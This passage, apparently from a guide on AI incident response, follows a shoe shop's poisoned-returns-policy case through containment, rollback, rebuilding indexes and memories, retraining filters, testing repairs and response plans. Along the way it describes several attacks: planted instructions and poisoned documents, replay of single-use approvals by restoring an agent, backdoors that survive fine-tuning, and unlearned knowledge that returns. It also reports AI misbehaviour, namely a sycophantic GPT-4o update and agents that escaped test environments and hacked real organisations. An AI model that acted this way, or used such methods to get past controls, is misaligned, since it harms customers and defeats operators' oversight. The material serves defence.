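The software can safely resend a pending request only if the bank still recognises its identifier. If the bank doesn't recognise identifiers at all, or discards them after a day and the restore happens after two, the software has to look for the payment on the account statement or ask a person.

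Changing whether the agent records an action before or after taking it doesn't remove this problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action it had recorded but never taken. The researchers caused an interruption every time, so these figures don't show how often live systems fail this way.

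The identifier also fails if the restored agent does something slightly different. It might pay two instalments of $250, or use another payment tool that doesn't consult the log. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, rerunning the steps after a checkpoint changed the result in a way that mattered in 68% of all runs. Vague wording in the saved state can also change what the agent does. An instruction to refund "today's" faulty orders covers different customers if the restore happens tomorrow, so the software should save the actual date.

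Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which would use a language model to compare each new request with the log. If only the reference or the time had changed, ACRFence would return the old response. If the amount or the recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. The researchers tested the attack but have not built this defence. The model might also mistake a second genuine $500 invoice from the same supplier for a repeat, whereas an identifier tied to the invoice number would distinguish the two.

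Crab, a checkpoint system for agents' sandboxes, takes a similar approach. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), it gives a restored agent stored responses so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. An employee lets it delete the data, restores it to the moment just after the approval, and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the ACRFence experiments, this worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used approvals. The shop should store that list on the server, where restoring the agent can't change it.

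### When later work depends on the bad action

Suppose the agent sets wrong prices for 300 kinds of shoe at 9:40, and nobody notices until 14:00. Restoring the shop's 9:30 backup would correct every price, but it would delete the 180 orders that customers have placed and paid for since then. Staff have also corrected 12 of the prices by hand.

The engineer should load the backup into a separate database and compare three values for each shoe: the price before the agent's change, the price the agent set, and the price now. For 288 shoes, the current price is still the one the agent set, so she can put the old price back. The prices of the other 12 have changed again, so she should leave them alone and ask the staff who changed them.

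That leaves the orders customers placed at the wrong prices. If 25 of the 180 orders include a mispriced pair, the shop has to decide whether to honour the price or cancel and refund each of those orders. To find the 25, the engineer needs a record of the prices each order used, much as she needed document versions to trace the false returns policy.

Undoing too much can do more harm than the original mistake. In one AgentRewind test, GPT-5.4 mini had repaired a software library correctly and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six files it was supposed to keep unchanged. Restarting from the beginning recovered the files but also discarded the repairs, and the agent failed to complete the task in 26 restarts. AgentRewind restored the checkpoint just before that command, kept the repairs and finished the task.

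That agent was working alone. When several agents or people share the same files, even a recent checkpoint may contain someone else's half-finished work or lack their latest changes. Zheng and colleagues list a complaint from users of the programming tool Cursor that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. RAC undoes everything in its log after a failure, including steps that were fine. Ding and colleagues found that almost all research on keeping agents' actions consistent deals with single agents, so operators running several agents can't yet rely on a tested method for undoing only one agent's work.

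The order of repairs also matters when good and bad data are mixed. In one AgentRewind task, passwords have leaked into a code repository's history, and colleagues' unfinished work survives only in old versions that no branch points to any more. The agent has to recover the work before removing the passwords, because deleting the old versions first would permanently destroy the work. Somebody still has to replace every password, because anyone who has already copied one could still use it.

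## Repairing the system and returning it to service

The shoe shop's engineer has moved the planted returns policy out of the assistant's reach, and staff are answering questions about returns for now. Before the assistant can answer them again, she has to repair every part that the attacker or the fault has changed. The quickest repair is often to roll back to an earlier version, which can work even if nobody yet understands what went wrong, as long as that version was sound.

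### Going back to an earlier model

An operator whose model is hosted by another company can usually return to the previous version in minutes by changing the version name in its settings, provided the host still offers that version. An operator that runs its own copy can do so only if it kept the old weights. Both should also restore the prompt, filters and settings they tested with the old version, because a prompt written for the new model may work badly with the old one.

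A provider with hundreds of millions of users needs longer to repair a system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it that could have confirmed the testers' impression. It trusted the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

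OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. They began the rollback on Monday, and it took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days, the last two with the improved prompt.

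A rollback suited this case because the fault had no single obvious source, and a rollback removed all the update's changes at once. Each change had looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Rolling back the update did not change the way OpenAI trained its models, so a later update could have had the same fault. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good. Its usual measurements alone could not have shown whether the repair had worked, because the faulty version had passed them.

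### Restoring the system prompt

A system prompt is short, so an engineer who has kept the approved version can restore it in minutes. She should then check that the live prompt's fingerprint matches the approved one's, and end open conversations, because their history may contain answers given under the bad prompt. Finding out how somebody changed the prompt usually takes longer.

xAI had to restore a prompt in May 2025, in one of the Grok incidents mentioned earlier. Somebody made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the company statement quoted by VentureBeat. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem was over after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation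 of the system prompt*. xAI gave the time of the change but not the time of its reversal, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how long the repair took.

The person who made the change bypassed xAI's prompt review process. IT-Online reports that xAI promised to add additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders examine each approved version, but they still have to trust that the live prompt is the same.

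Restoring Grok's prompt after an earlier unapproved change had not prevented another one. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change. Three months later, somebody was still able to get a change past review. heise online notes that xAI did not explain how this person had such extensive access or why the change went unnoticed at first.

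An operator may also struggle to tell which bad answers the changed prompt caused. Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll around the same time, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the change had caused this. An engineer with both prompts can investigate by asking the same question many times with each one.

### When an older version does not help

A rollback may restore a version with the same weakness, such as an older model that reads the same planted policy. It can also remove protections that the operator has added since, which is dangerous if an attacker is still active.

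An operator may need to release a new version instead of restoring an old one. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add an instruction to version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant. The instruction directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error kept it from running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that Amazon revoked the token, removed the instruction and released version 1.85.0. If Amazon had restored the previous version without revoking the token, the attacker could have inserted the instruction again.

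Poisoned data can also remain after the model that read it is replaced. In May 2026, malicious software packages added startup commands to the settings of coding agents and text editors, which collected passwords again whenever a programmer started the agent or opened the project. Replacing the model or clearing the conversation would have left these commands in place. Matsuoka therefore recommends that responders check and rebuild everything that persists between sessions, including memories, document indexes, summaries, startup files and add-ons. He analyzes other people's findings and does not test this procedure, but the startup commands are a good reason to follow it.

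Sometimes nobody knows when the compromise began. Suppose the shop has 32 nightly copies of its document index and knows only that the oldest is clean and the newest is bad. The engineer can find the first bad copy in about five tests by checking the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This works only if the fault persists in every later copy.

Ten tries per copy are plenty for the planted policy, which produced the false promise 79% of the time, but a fault that appears in only 2% of answers would need about 150 tries.

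This search finds the first copy that produces the known symptom, but the attacker may have gained access weeks earlier and planted something nobody has noticed. If the access logs don't go back far enough to rule this out, the shop should rebuild the index from the original documents instead of trusting any of the copies.

### Removing poisoned documents

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes an invented incident much like the shoe shop's. A hidden instruction in an FAQ document makes a call centre's AI system tell customers that all returns are free. In the version where the companies are unprepared, nobody can find the cause, and the managers pause the service and return the project to a trial. In the prepared version, the monitoring system flags the edit, isolates the document and switches to a safe copy.

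The institute also recommends a fallback that works without retrieved documents. The shop would have to restrict this fallback to subjects other than returns, since its assistant promised free returns in 24 of 300 test runs with retrieval switched off.

There may be other planted files, so the engineer lists everything that arrived through the same upload form or from the same account as the first one, and everything else that changed around the same time. She also searches for similar wording, hidden text, and documents that appear unusually often in the search results for questions about returns. Suppose 46 documents have come through the supplier form since the last approved version of the index. Staff ask each supplier to confirm its files, and nobody recognises three of them.

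Deleting those three files may not remove their contents from the index. A retrieval index typically stores documents as short passages, each with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning and is used to find related text). The index may also contain summaries or saved search results based on the deleted files. CoSAI advises responders to remove a suspicious item from the index, have a person review it, and then regenerate embeddings for items that pass.

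The engineer should build the new index alongside the old one, using the originals of the approved documents and the 43 confirmed files, and switch the assistant over when the new index passes its tests. At 50 passages a second, rebuilding an index of 100,000 passages takes about 33 minutes. Reviewing 46 documents at five minutes each takes almost four hours, so the shop would gain little from faster software.

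The old index may still contain useful evidence, so she keeps it where the assistant can't read it. She also has to stop any nightly job that copies supplier files into the document store, or the planted policy could be back the next morning.

### Clearing memories based on the poison

If the assistant keeps memories about customers between conversations, it may have saved the false policy and written new memories based on it. Cleaning the document index doesn't remove those memories.

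To find them, the engineer alternates between conversations and memory entries until she finds nothing new. The table shows a possible result for the 1,140 customers, assuming each had one conversation in which the model received the planted document.

| What the engineer searches for | Number found |
|---|---|
| Conversations that received the planted document | 1,140 |
| Memory entries written in those conversations | 310 |
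| Later conversations that read any of those entries | 85 |
| Memory entries written in those later conversations | 12 |
| Conversations that read any of the 12 entries | 0 |

She now has 322 entries to quarantine. Most may be harmless, such as a shoe size, and the shop can recreate those from what the customers wrote. Searching the memory for "free returns" would have been quicker but less reliable. Matsuoka cites research showing that an agent can form memories by condensing old conversations or turning past experience into general procedures, so these entries may not contain the original wording.

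The assistant's memory should still show that the shop told 900 customers returns were free, because the assistant will need this record when they come back. The shop's software can replace each false entry with a dated note that gives the mistaken promise, the correct policy and what the shop has agreed to do for that customer.

Tracing only works if the logs link each memory to the conversation that produced it. Without those links, the shop would have to remove everything the assistant has stored since the attack, or all of its memories if nobody knows the date. If several agents share memories, the shop should also stop them from synchronising until all the copies are clean, because otherwise one agent could copy the false policy back to the others.

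### Updating filters from a few attacks

When attackers find a new way past a filter, the operator can turn their successful attempts into training examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on six jailbreak techniques and three language models. For each technique, another language model wrote 1,000 attacks similar to an observed one but aimed at other forbidden requests. The researchers then trained the filter on these attacks and on harmless requests, and adjusted its threshold to avoid refusing more requests overall.

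Retraining the filter on one example of each technique reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. The success rate fell by 93.6% for altered versions of the techniques, such as one that used Morse code instead of a different cipher. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to block, which worked well against the original techniques but much less well against the altered ones. A pattern is therefore a reasonable stopgap while the operator retrains the filter.

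Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could recognise a successful attack afterwards, but operators often can't. Later work suggests that some attacks need more than a quick update. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter reached its best performance after a median of two training steps. Complex attacks took longer, and even at its best the filter often blocked a smaller share of them than of simpler ones.

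*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from live use. It describes the system that updates a filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The software keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones. A typical update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs an extra round of training. Updates used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours.

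The threats included role-playing prompts and requests for help with gambling. The table compares the filter that Sangfor deployed in March 2026 with the versions it trained on these two threats.

| Threat | Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Before | 42.58% | 17.79% |
| Gambling | After | 98.88% | 1.50% |
| Role-play | Before | 97.38% | 66.87% |
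| Role-play | After | 97.70% | 1.71% |

For role-play, almost all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. An operator that counted only blocked attacks would have thought the old filter was fine.

Sangfor releases an update automatically only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower the F1 score. Sangfor builds each update from the same base model and the examples collected for all the threats so far, so it can discard a bad update without leaving traces of it in the next one.

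Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues tested it on fresh examples and on attacks reproduced from other research, but not against people trying to beat the updated filter. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't handle an attack spread over a long conversation.

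Sangfor has a person confirm each threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a more automatic approach. Software searches for new public collections of jailbreaks every week or month and uses popularity as a rough guide to quality. Nobody reviews the additions, so an attacker might be able to weaken such a filter by publishing a misleading collection and making it look popular.

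A filter doesn't change the model, so a harmful request that gets past it may still work. For a planted falsehood like the shoe shop's, the check against approved fees is more useful, and the shop can add it within minutes.

### Retraining a model that someone has tampered with

The provider, or an operator with its own copy, can fine-tune a faulty model on examples of the desired behaviour. This can take hours for a small model. The training step for Sangfor's filter, which has 1.7 billion weights, takes about six hours on eight high-end processors. Fine-tuning a large model can take much longer, especially if someone has to write the examples.

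Fine-tuning may correct a reported failure without removing its cause. An attacker who tampers with a model's training can give it a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it ignore its safety rules. A user might report one harmful answer without knowing that an odd phrase in the prompt caused it. *Patcher* (2026) warns that the trigger can still work in other prompts after the model's response to the reported prompt has been corrected.

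According to Matsuoka's review, ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, although one specialised method improved removal in the models tested. He also describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models trained to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the scanner's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It missed five backdoored models, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

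An operator with a tampered model should replace it with weights from before the tampering. If no such copy exists, the operator has to find and remove the bad training data and retrain the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that the operator may be able to limit this work to the affected data and behaviour. If the operator doesn't know who tampered with the model or when, starting from a different model is probably better.

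### Does removed knowledge come back?

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as a person's private details or how to make a biological weapon, without damaging its other abilities. Afterward, the model may stop answering questions on the subject but still contain much of the information.

Compressing a model after unlearning can bring back the information that was removed. To save memory, operators often store each weight in four bits, which allow only 16 different values. Suppose 0.2 and 0.3 are neighbouring values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.29 to 0.27, both round to 0.3, and the change disappears. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives this rounding as the reason compressed models can recover what they had apparently forgotten.

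*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that a study presented at a 2025 conference recovered up to 83% of the knowledge that unlearning had removed by compressing the model. The 2026 paper tested six unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, using questions about dangerous biology. After compression to four bits, knowledge returned with every method that works by further training, and scores rose by 0.06 to 0.07.

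The same paper proposes concentrating the changes in the weights that matter most. If the overall size of the change stays the same, limiting it to 1% of the weights makes each weight's change ten times larger (the square root of 100), so it is more likely to survive rounding. With this method, the score on dangerous biology fell by another 0.040 after compression.

Other recent methods also withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of the removed knowledge after compression to eight or four bits, although four-bit compression made the model somewhat worse overall. Results in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) were mixed. After compression, a score for remembered knowledge fell by 5.42 points for books but rose by 9.43 points, to 28.80, for news articles.

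Removed knowledge can return through further training as well as through compression. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers removed a model's ability in Korean or in multiplication and division, then trained it on the subject again. Models treated with standard unlearning methods relearned quickly. When the researchers instead trained a new model from random weights to imitate the treated one, the new model showed the same gaps and relearned much more slowly. However, this method requires training a whole new model.

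Rephrasing a question can also reveal knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that rephrasing changed the accuracy of models treated with one method, ELM. Several other methods resisted it, though some may have done so only because they had damaged the model's general abilities. *Representational Inertia* (2026) also found that unlearned models retained part of the supposedly removed knowledge.

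*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends testing for leftover information by comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Both models receive the same small amount of training on the forbidden subject. If the unlearned model consistently learns the subject faster, it probably still contains some of the information. The operator should run such tests on the compressed version it will deploy.

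Another option is to leave the weights alone and redirect the model's internal activations when someone asks about a forbidden subject. In the redirection paper, this reduced a model's accuracy on dangerous cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Accuracy on a general test fell by less than one point. This repair protects only a system whose operator controls how the model runs, because the knowledge is still in the weights and anyone with a copy of them could run the model without the redirection.

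### Testing the repair

The engineer first replays the incident by sending the original question to a copy of the repaired system, with the same settings as before, and checking that the false promise no longer appears. She then tries variants of the question, in case the repair works only for the original wording, and harmless questions that resemble it, in case the repair blocks too much.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) shows why she needs both. The researchers collected harmful requests that particular models had answered and tried four repairs that alter a model's activations as it runs. For each request, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure as the original request and five that reused its key words. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on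 50 such failures, along with its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

| Repair | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.28% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.78% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.47% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.09% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.21% |

CAST left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests similar to the harmful ones rose from 3% to 29%. An operator who relied on MMLU alone would have missed this. Such damage isn't inevitable. AlphaSteer made a different model, Qwen2.5-3B, refuse 92.5% of the harmful requests while still accepting 94.2% of the harmless ones.

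For the shoe shop, variants would include "Do I pay the postage?" and the same question in Spanish. Harmless neighbouring questions would include "Is delivery free?" and "Can I return faulty shoes for free?" If the engineer had only blocked the phrase "returns are free", the assistant might now refuse to tell customers that returns are free for faulty shoes. She also runs the shop's canary prompts to check ordinary tasks such as order lookups.

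### What a clean test proves

Suppose the engineer runs 3,000 trials and sees no false promise. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The trials would cost about $47 at the prices used earlier, not counting reasoning tokens. If one of the 3,000 fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%, and she would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

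The result applies only to the kind of questions used in the trials. Asking one question 3,000 times would test only that question, so she should draw the questions at random from the shop's records. Even then, the limit won't apply if a new product or a holiday rush brings different questions. She should also clear the assistant's memory between trials so that one answer can't influence the next.

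The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. If one phrasing in 100,000 triggers the fault, 3,000 random trials have only a 3% chance of finding it, but an attacker can keep trying new phrasings and reuse any that works. The shop therefore needs a separate test, in which someone who knows how the repair works spends a fixed time trying to defeat it. If the tester hasn't succeeded after a day, the shop knows that the repair can withstand a day of that person's effort, but it can't convert that result into a failure rate.

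### Restoring access in stages

Tests on a copy can miss problems that appear only with real customers, so the shop should return the assistant to service gradually. CoSAI recommends restoring the most important functions first, with extra logging, scheduled reviews and approval from managers at key stages.

The shop receives about 1,000 questions a day about returns. The table shows how likely staff are to see at least one false promise in a day if they read every answer the assistant gives to these questions.

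| Share of returns questions sent to the assistant | Answers a day | Chance of noticing a 2% fault in a day | Chance of noticing a 0.1% fault in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 50% | 500 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 100% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

At the 1% stage, the shop would soon notice if the repair had failed completely, because about eight of the ten answers would contain the promise. That stage is almost useless for finding rare faults, because collecting 3,000 answers at ten a day would take 300 days. The shop therefore has to look for rare faults in the trials on the copy and use the early stages to limit the harm from any that the trials missed. It could reasonably spend one day at 1% and a few at 10% before moving to 50%.

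Responders should also restore an agent's permissions gradually. Matsuoka recommends restoring access to networks and messaging in steps, and only after responders have replaced passwords and keys, checked the rules on the agent's tools and run canary tests. The shop's agent could start by drafting refunds for staff to approve, then issue refunds of up to $20 without approval, and later return to its normal limit.

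The shop should decide in advance what would make it go back a stage. One false promise about returns is enough, since the repaired assistant should almost never make one. Slower deliveries or a few more complaints might call for an investigation first. Written rules make the manager on duty less likely to excuse a bad result because customers are waiting.

The closer watch also has to last long enough to catch false memories, since a false memory has no effect until the customer it concerns comes back, and many people buy shoes only a few times a year. The shop can stop reading every answer after a few weeks, but it should keep the automatic check for false promises running for at least a year.

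## Response plans, divided responsibilities and duties to report

During the incident, the shoe shop's engineer had to work out whether she could stop refunds without asking anyone, which copy of the documents to trust, and how to reach the model's provider at night. The shop could have settled these questions months earlier in an incident response plan, which records such decisions and the phone numbers and access rights people need to carry them out.

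### What a usable plan contains

A response plan starts with an inventory. CoSAI wants operators to list every model in production, with its owner, its data, its risks and how much the business depends on it. The shop's list must also cover the system prompt, document store, memory and tools, since the false returns policy came from a document.

Large companies may find even this step hard, because their incident responders often have little say over which agents the company uses. Hinton (2026), in *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, reports a survey in which security teams led the approval of agents at only 6% of the companies that used them. At the other companies, responders might not learn about an agent until it misbehaves.

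The table shows what the shop's plan could contain. NIST asks operators to verify these abilities, so the table also shows how the shop could check each entry.

| Part of the plan | The shop's entry | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Each component, its owner and everyone who can change it | Pick a recent answer and have an engineer name every component that produced it |
| Authority to switch off | The engineer on duty may disable any tool; three named managers may stop the whole assistant | Phone the managers one night without warning |
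| Criteria for an incident | The severity scale, with examples | Give two engineers the same ten past alarms and compare their answers |
| Backups | Approved prompts, documents and settings, stored where the assistant's accounts can't change them | Restore them to a separate machine and run the canary prompts |
| Fallback | Staff answer returns questions from a printed policy | Work this way for an hour on an ordinary day |
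| Provider contact | Emergency number, account number and the relevant contract clause | Send a test request at a weekend and time the reply |

The shop's plan lists three managers because one may be asleep. If each manager answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, a plan that lists only one will fail on one night in five. Listing three reduces that to fewer than one night in a hundred, provided the managers' absences are unrelated.

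Decisions other than switching a system off also need an owner. In CoSAI's example matrix of roles, an engineer declares the incident and the incident commander is accountable for that decision, while the lawyers only need to be informed. Communications staff write public statements, and legal and compliance staff are accountable for them. This division is sensible for an emergency because nobody has to wait for a lawyer before declaring an incident, but somebody still checks a statement before customers read it.

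In slides for NIST's May workshop, Google describes a central hub that holds all critical information about an incident. The hub runs the main communication channels, keeps one live document as the agreed record, notifies executives and organises the response. A small organisation can give this job to one person with a shared document. If no one does it, the engineer may be working from a count of 1,140 affected customers while the person drafting the apology has heard 900.

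CoSAI also recommends a playbook for each likely type of incident. It describes how to recognise the incident, judge its severity, contain it, remove the cause and restore service, and includes messages that managers have already approved. The shop might start with one playbook for false promises and one for unauthorised refunds. It should keep copies outside its own network in case an attacker locks staff out.

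A plan should also cover near misses. For agents that exceed their limits, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a near miss as an event that caused no damage but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An example is an agent that tries to email the customer list but is blocked by a filter. The business learns about the same weakness as it would from a leak, but no customer data is exposed.

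### Rehearsing the plan

In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. The shoe shop could write a similar exercise based on the planted policy. The facilitator reads out the refunds clerk's message, and ten minutes later announces that the provider's status page shows no fault. After twenty minutes, the manager who can stop the assistant isn't answering her phone. After forty, a customer has posted a screenshot of the promise and a reporter wants a comment.

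An hour-long discussion can reveal that two people each thought the other would phone the provider. The shop also needs a technical drill to check whether the backup is readable and the engineer still has access to the logs. In the drill, someone plants a harmless false sentence in a test copy of the documents, and the engineer has to find it, remove it and list the test customers who received it, while somebody times each step.

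Incident response drills should include failures that no attacker caused. In-Q-Tel sorts AI failures into intentional ones, such as data poisoning and backdoors, and unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error. A team that has only practised responding to break-ins may lose time looking for an intruder when a model confabulates.

Frequent small tests are more useful than a rare large one. If the shop restores its backups successfully four times a year, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Fifty-two successful weekly restores lower that limit to about 6%. Software can run the weekly restores, so staff can spend their time on the parts that only people can practise.

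Companies may need such a plan often. In the survey that Hinton describes, 77% of 501 US IT and security leaders said that an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, including 57% with a confirmed case. The polling company Censuswide ran the survey in September 2026 for IRONSCALES, which sells AI-powered email security.

The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but Hinton calls the definition of an incident broad, and the sponsor benefits from a high number. All the respondents worked at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees, so the figures may not apply to the shoe shop.

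These percentages measure companies' exposure to incidents, not their readiness to respond. To measure readiness, a survey would have to ask when each company last switched off an agent or restored a backup, and how long it took. Asking whether a company "has a plan" would probably produce a more flattering but less useful number.

### What the main guides offer

NIST's general guide, SP 800-61r3, covers incidents in any organisation's computer systems. CoSAI's framework adds AI-specific details for each of its stages. Under governance, for example, an operator decides who may put new model weights into service, and under recovery the operator retrains the model from a trusted baseline and tests the result before going live.

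The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the Canadian edition of guidance that six agencies from the US and its allies issued in May. It covers agents, particularly in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies see a use for agents in repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. An operator can limit an incident in advance by restricting agents to such tasks, for example by letting an agent only draft refunds so that it can't send money to the wrong card.

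NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices in October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say these may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

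| Guide | Main audience | Scope | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's SP 800-61r3 (April 2025) | Any organisation | Cybersecurity incidents | The common cycle on which the others build |
| CoSAI (October 2025) | Security teams, engineers and managers | Security incidents in AI systems, with some coverage of drift and bias | Roles, playbooks, containment by type of system |
| Japan AI Safety Institute (January 2026) | Senior managers, response teams and policymakers | Detection through recovery | A grid for finding gaps in what an operator can see and control |
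| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and five other agencies (May 2026) | Defenders, especially in critical infrastructure and defence | Adoption of agents | Limits on which tasks to give an agent |
| NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026) | Organisations training or evaluating capable agents | Agents that exceed their operator's limits | Near misses, drills, notice to victims and government |

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is the least like a manual. The institute says it isn't offering a list of best practices, and the book covers only the emergency, from detection to recovery. Its main tool is a grid based on whether the operator can observe what the system is doing and whether the operator can control it. The grid is shown below, with added examples from the shoe shop.

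| | The shop can control it | The shop can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **The shop can observe it** | *Ideal.* The logs identify the planted document, and an engineer removes it | *Limited control.* Tests show that the hosted model invents a policy, but the shop can't change the weights |
| **The shop can't observe it** | *Limited observation.* The shop can switch the assistant off but has no record of which document misled it | *Unmanaged.* A courier's agent changes delivery dates, and the shop has neither its logs nor a way to stop it |

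A single assistant can have components in all four boxes, so an operator should place each component in its inventory on the grid to see where to spend money. Better logs would move a component up from the bottom row. For a component in the right-hand column, the shop needs a contract, a replacement, or a filter between it and the customer.

The grid's box for limited observation matters because an operator who can't find the faulty part has to switch off far more than necessary. The box is easy to underrate because having an off switch feels safe. The institute's evidence for the grid consists of invented before-and-after stories in which the prepared companies do well. The grid's logic is still sound, and filling in the grid takes an afternoon.

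A response plan based only on the October practices could overlook prompt injection, because the agencies don't count an injection as the primary cause of a "control incident". NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, a wider audience than the document's own. Its press release also describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impact "outside of the user's intent".

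A refund triggered by a prompt injection would fit that description but not the document's definition. An operator should therefore list prompt injections explicitly in its response plan, as attacks under the general security guide, rather than rely on either wording to cover them.

### One response process or two

The guides' publishers mostly agree that the established incident response process still applies to AI systems. CoSAI leaves general incident response to existing frameworks. The Japan AI Safety Institute says in the summary edition of its book that NIST's cycle remains valid for AI systems, although the measures within each stage will change. In the full edition, however, the institute's staff argue that frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately address some situations unique to AI, such as uncontrollable abnormal behaviour and decisions whose basis nobody can observe. They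 worry that responders who can't tell how far an incident extends will suspend entire systems unnecessarily.

NIST's general guide defines a security incident as an event that jeopardises information or an information system, or violates a law or security policy. This definition has a gap, because a security team could reasonably use it to turn away a clerk who reports a returns policy that an AI system made up.

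But a separate AI process would cause delays, because responders can't tell at first which kind of incident they have. Suppose the large retailer had two teams, staff picked the wrong one half the time, and a handover took 40 minutes. The average delay would be 20 minutes, which at 10,000 requests an hour with 2% harmful outputs means about 67 more harmful outputs per incident. Widening the trigger of the existing process would cause much less delay, because the same duty engineer takes the alarm and calls in whoever understands the model.

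The case for new response plans is strongest for capable agents. Responders can lock out an intruder by changing passwords, but an agent that exceeds its limits may hold valid passwords because its job requires them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to build in ways to stop the agents quickly.

The agencies also caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor an agent. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

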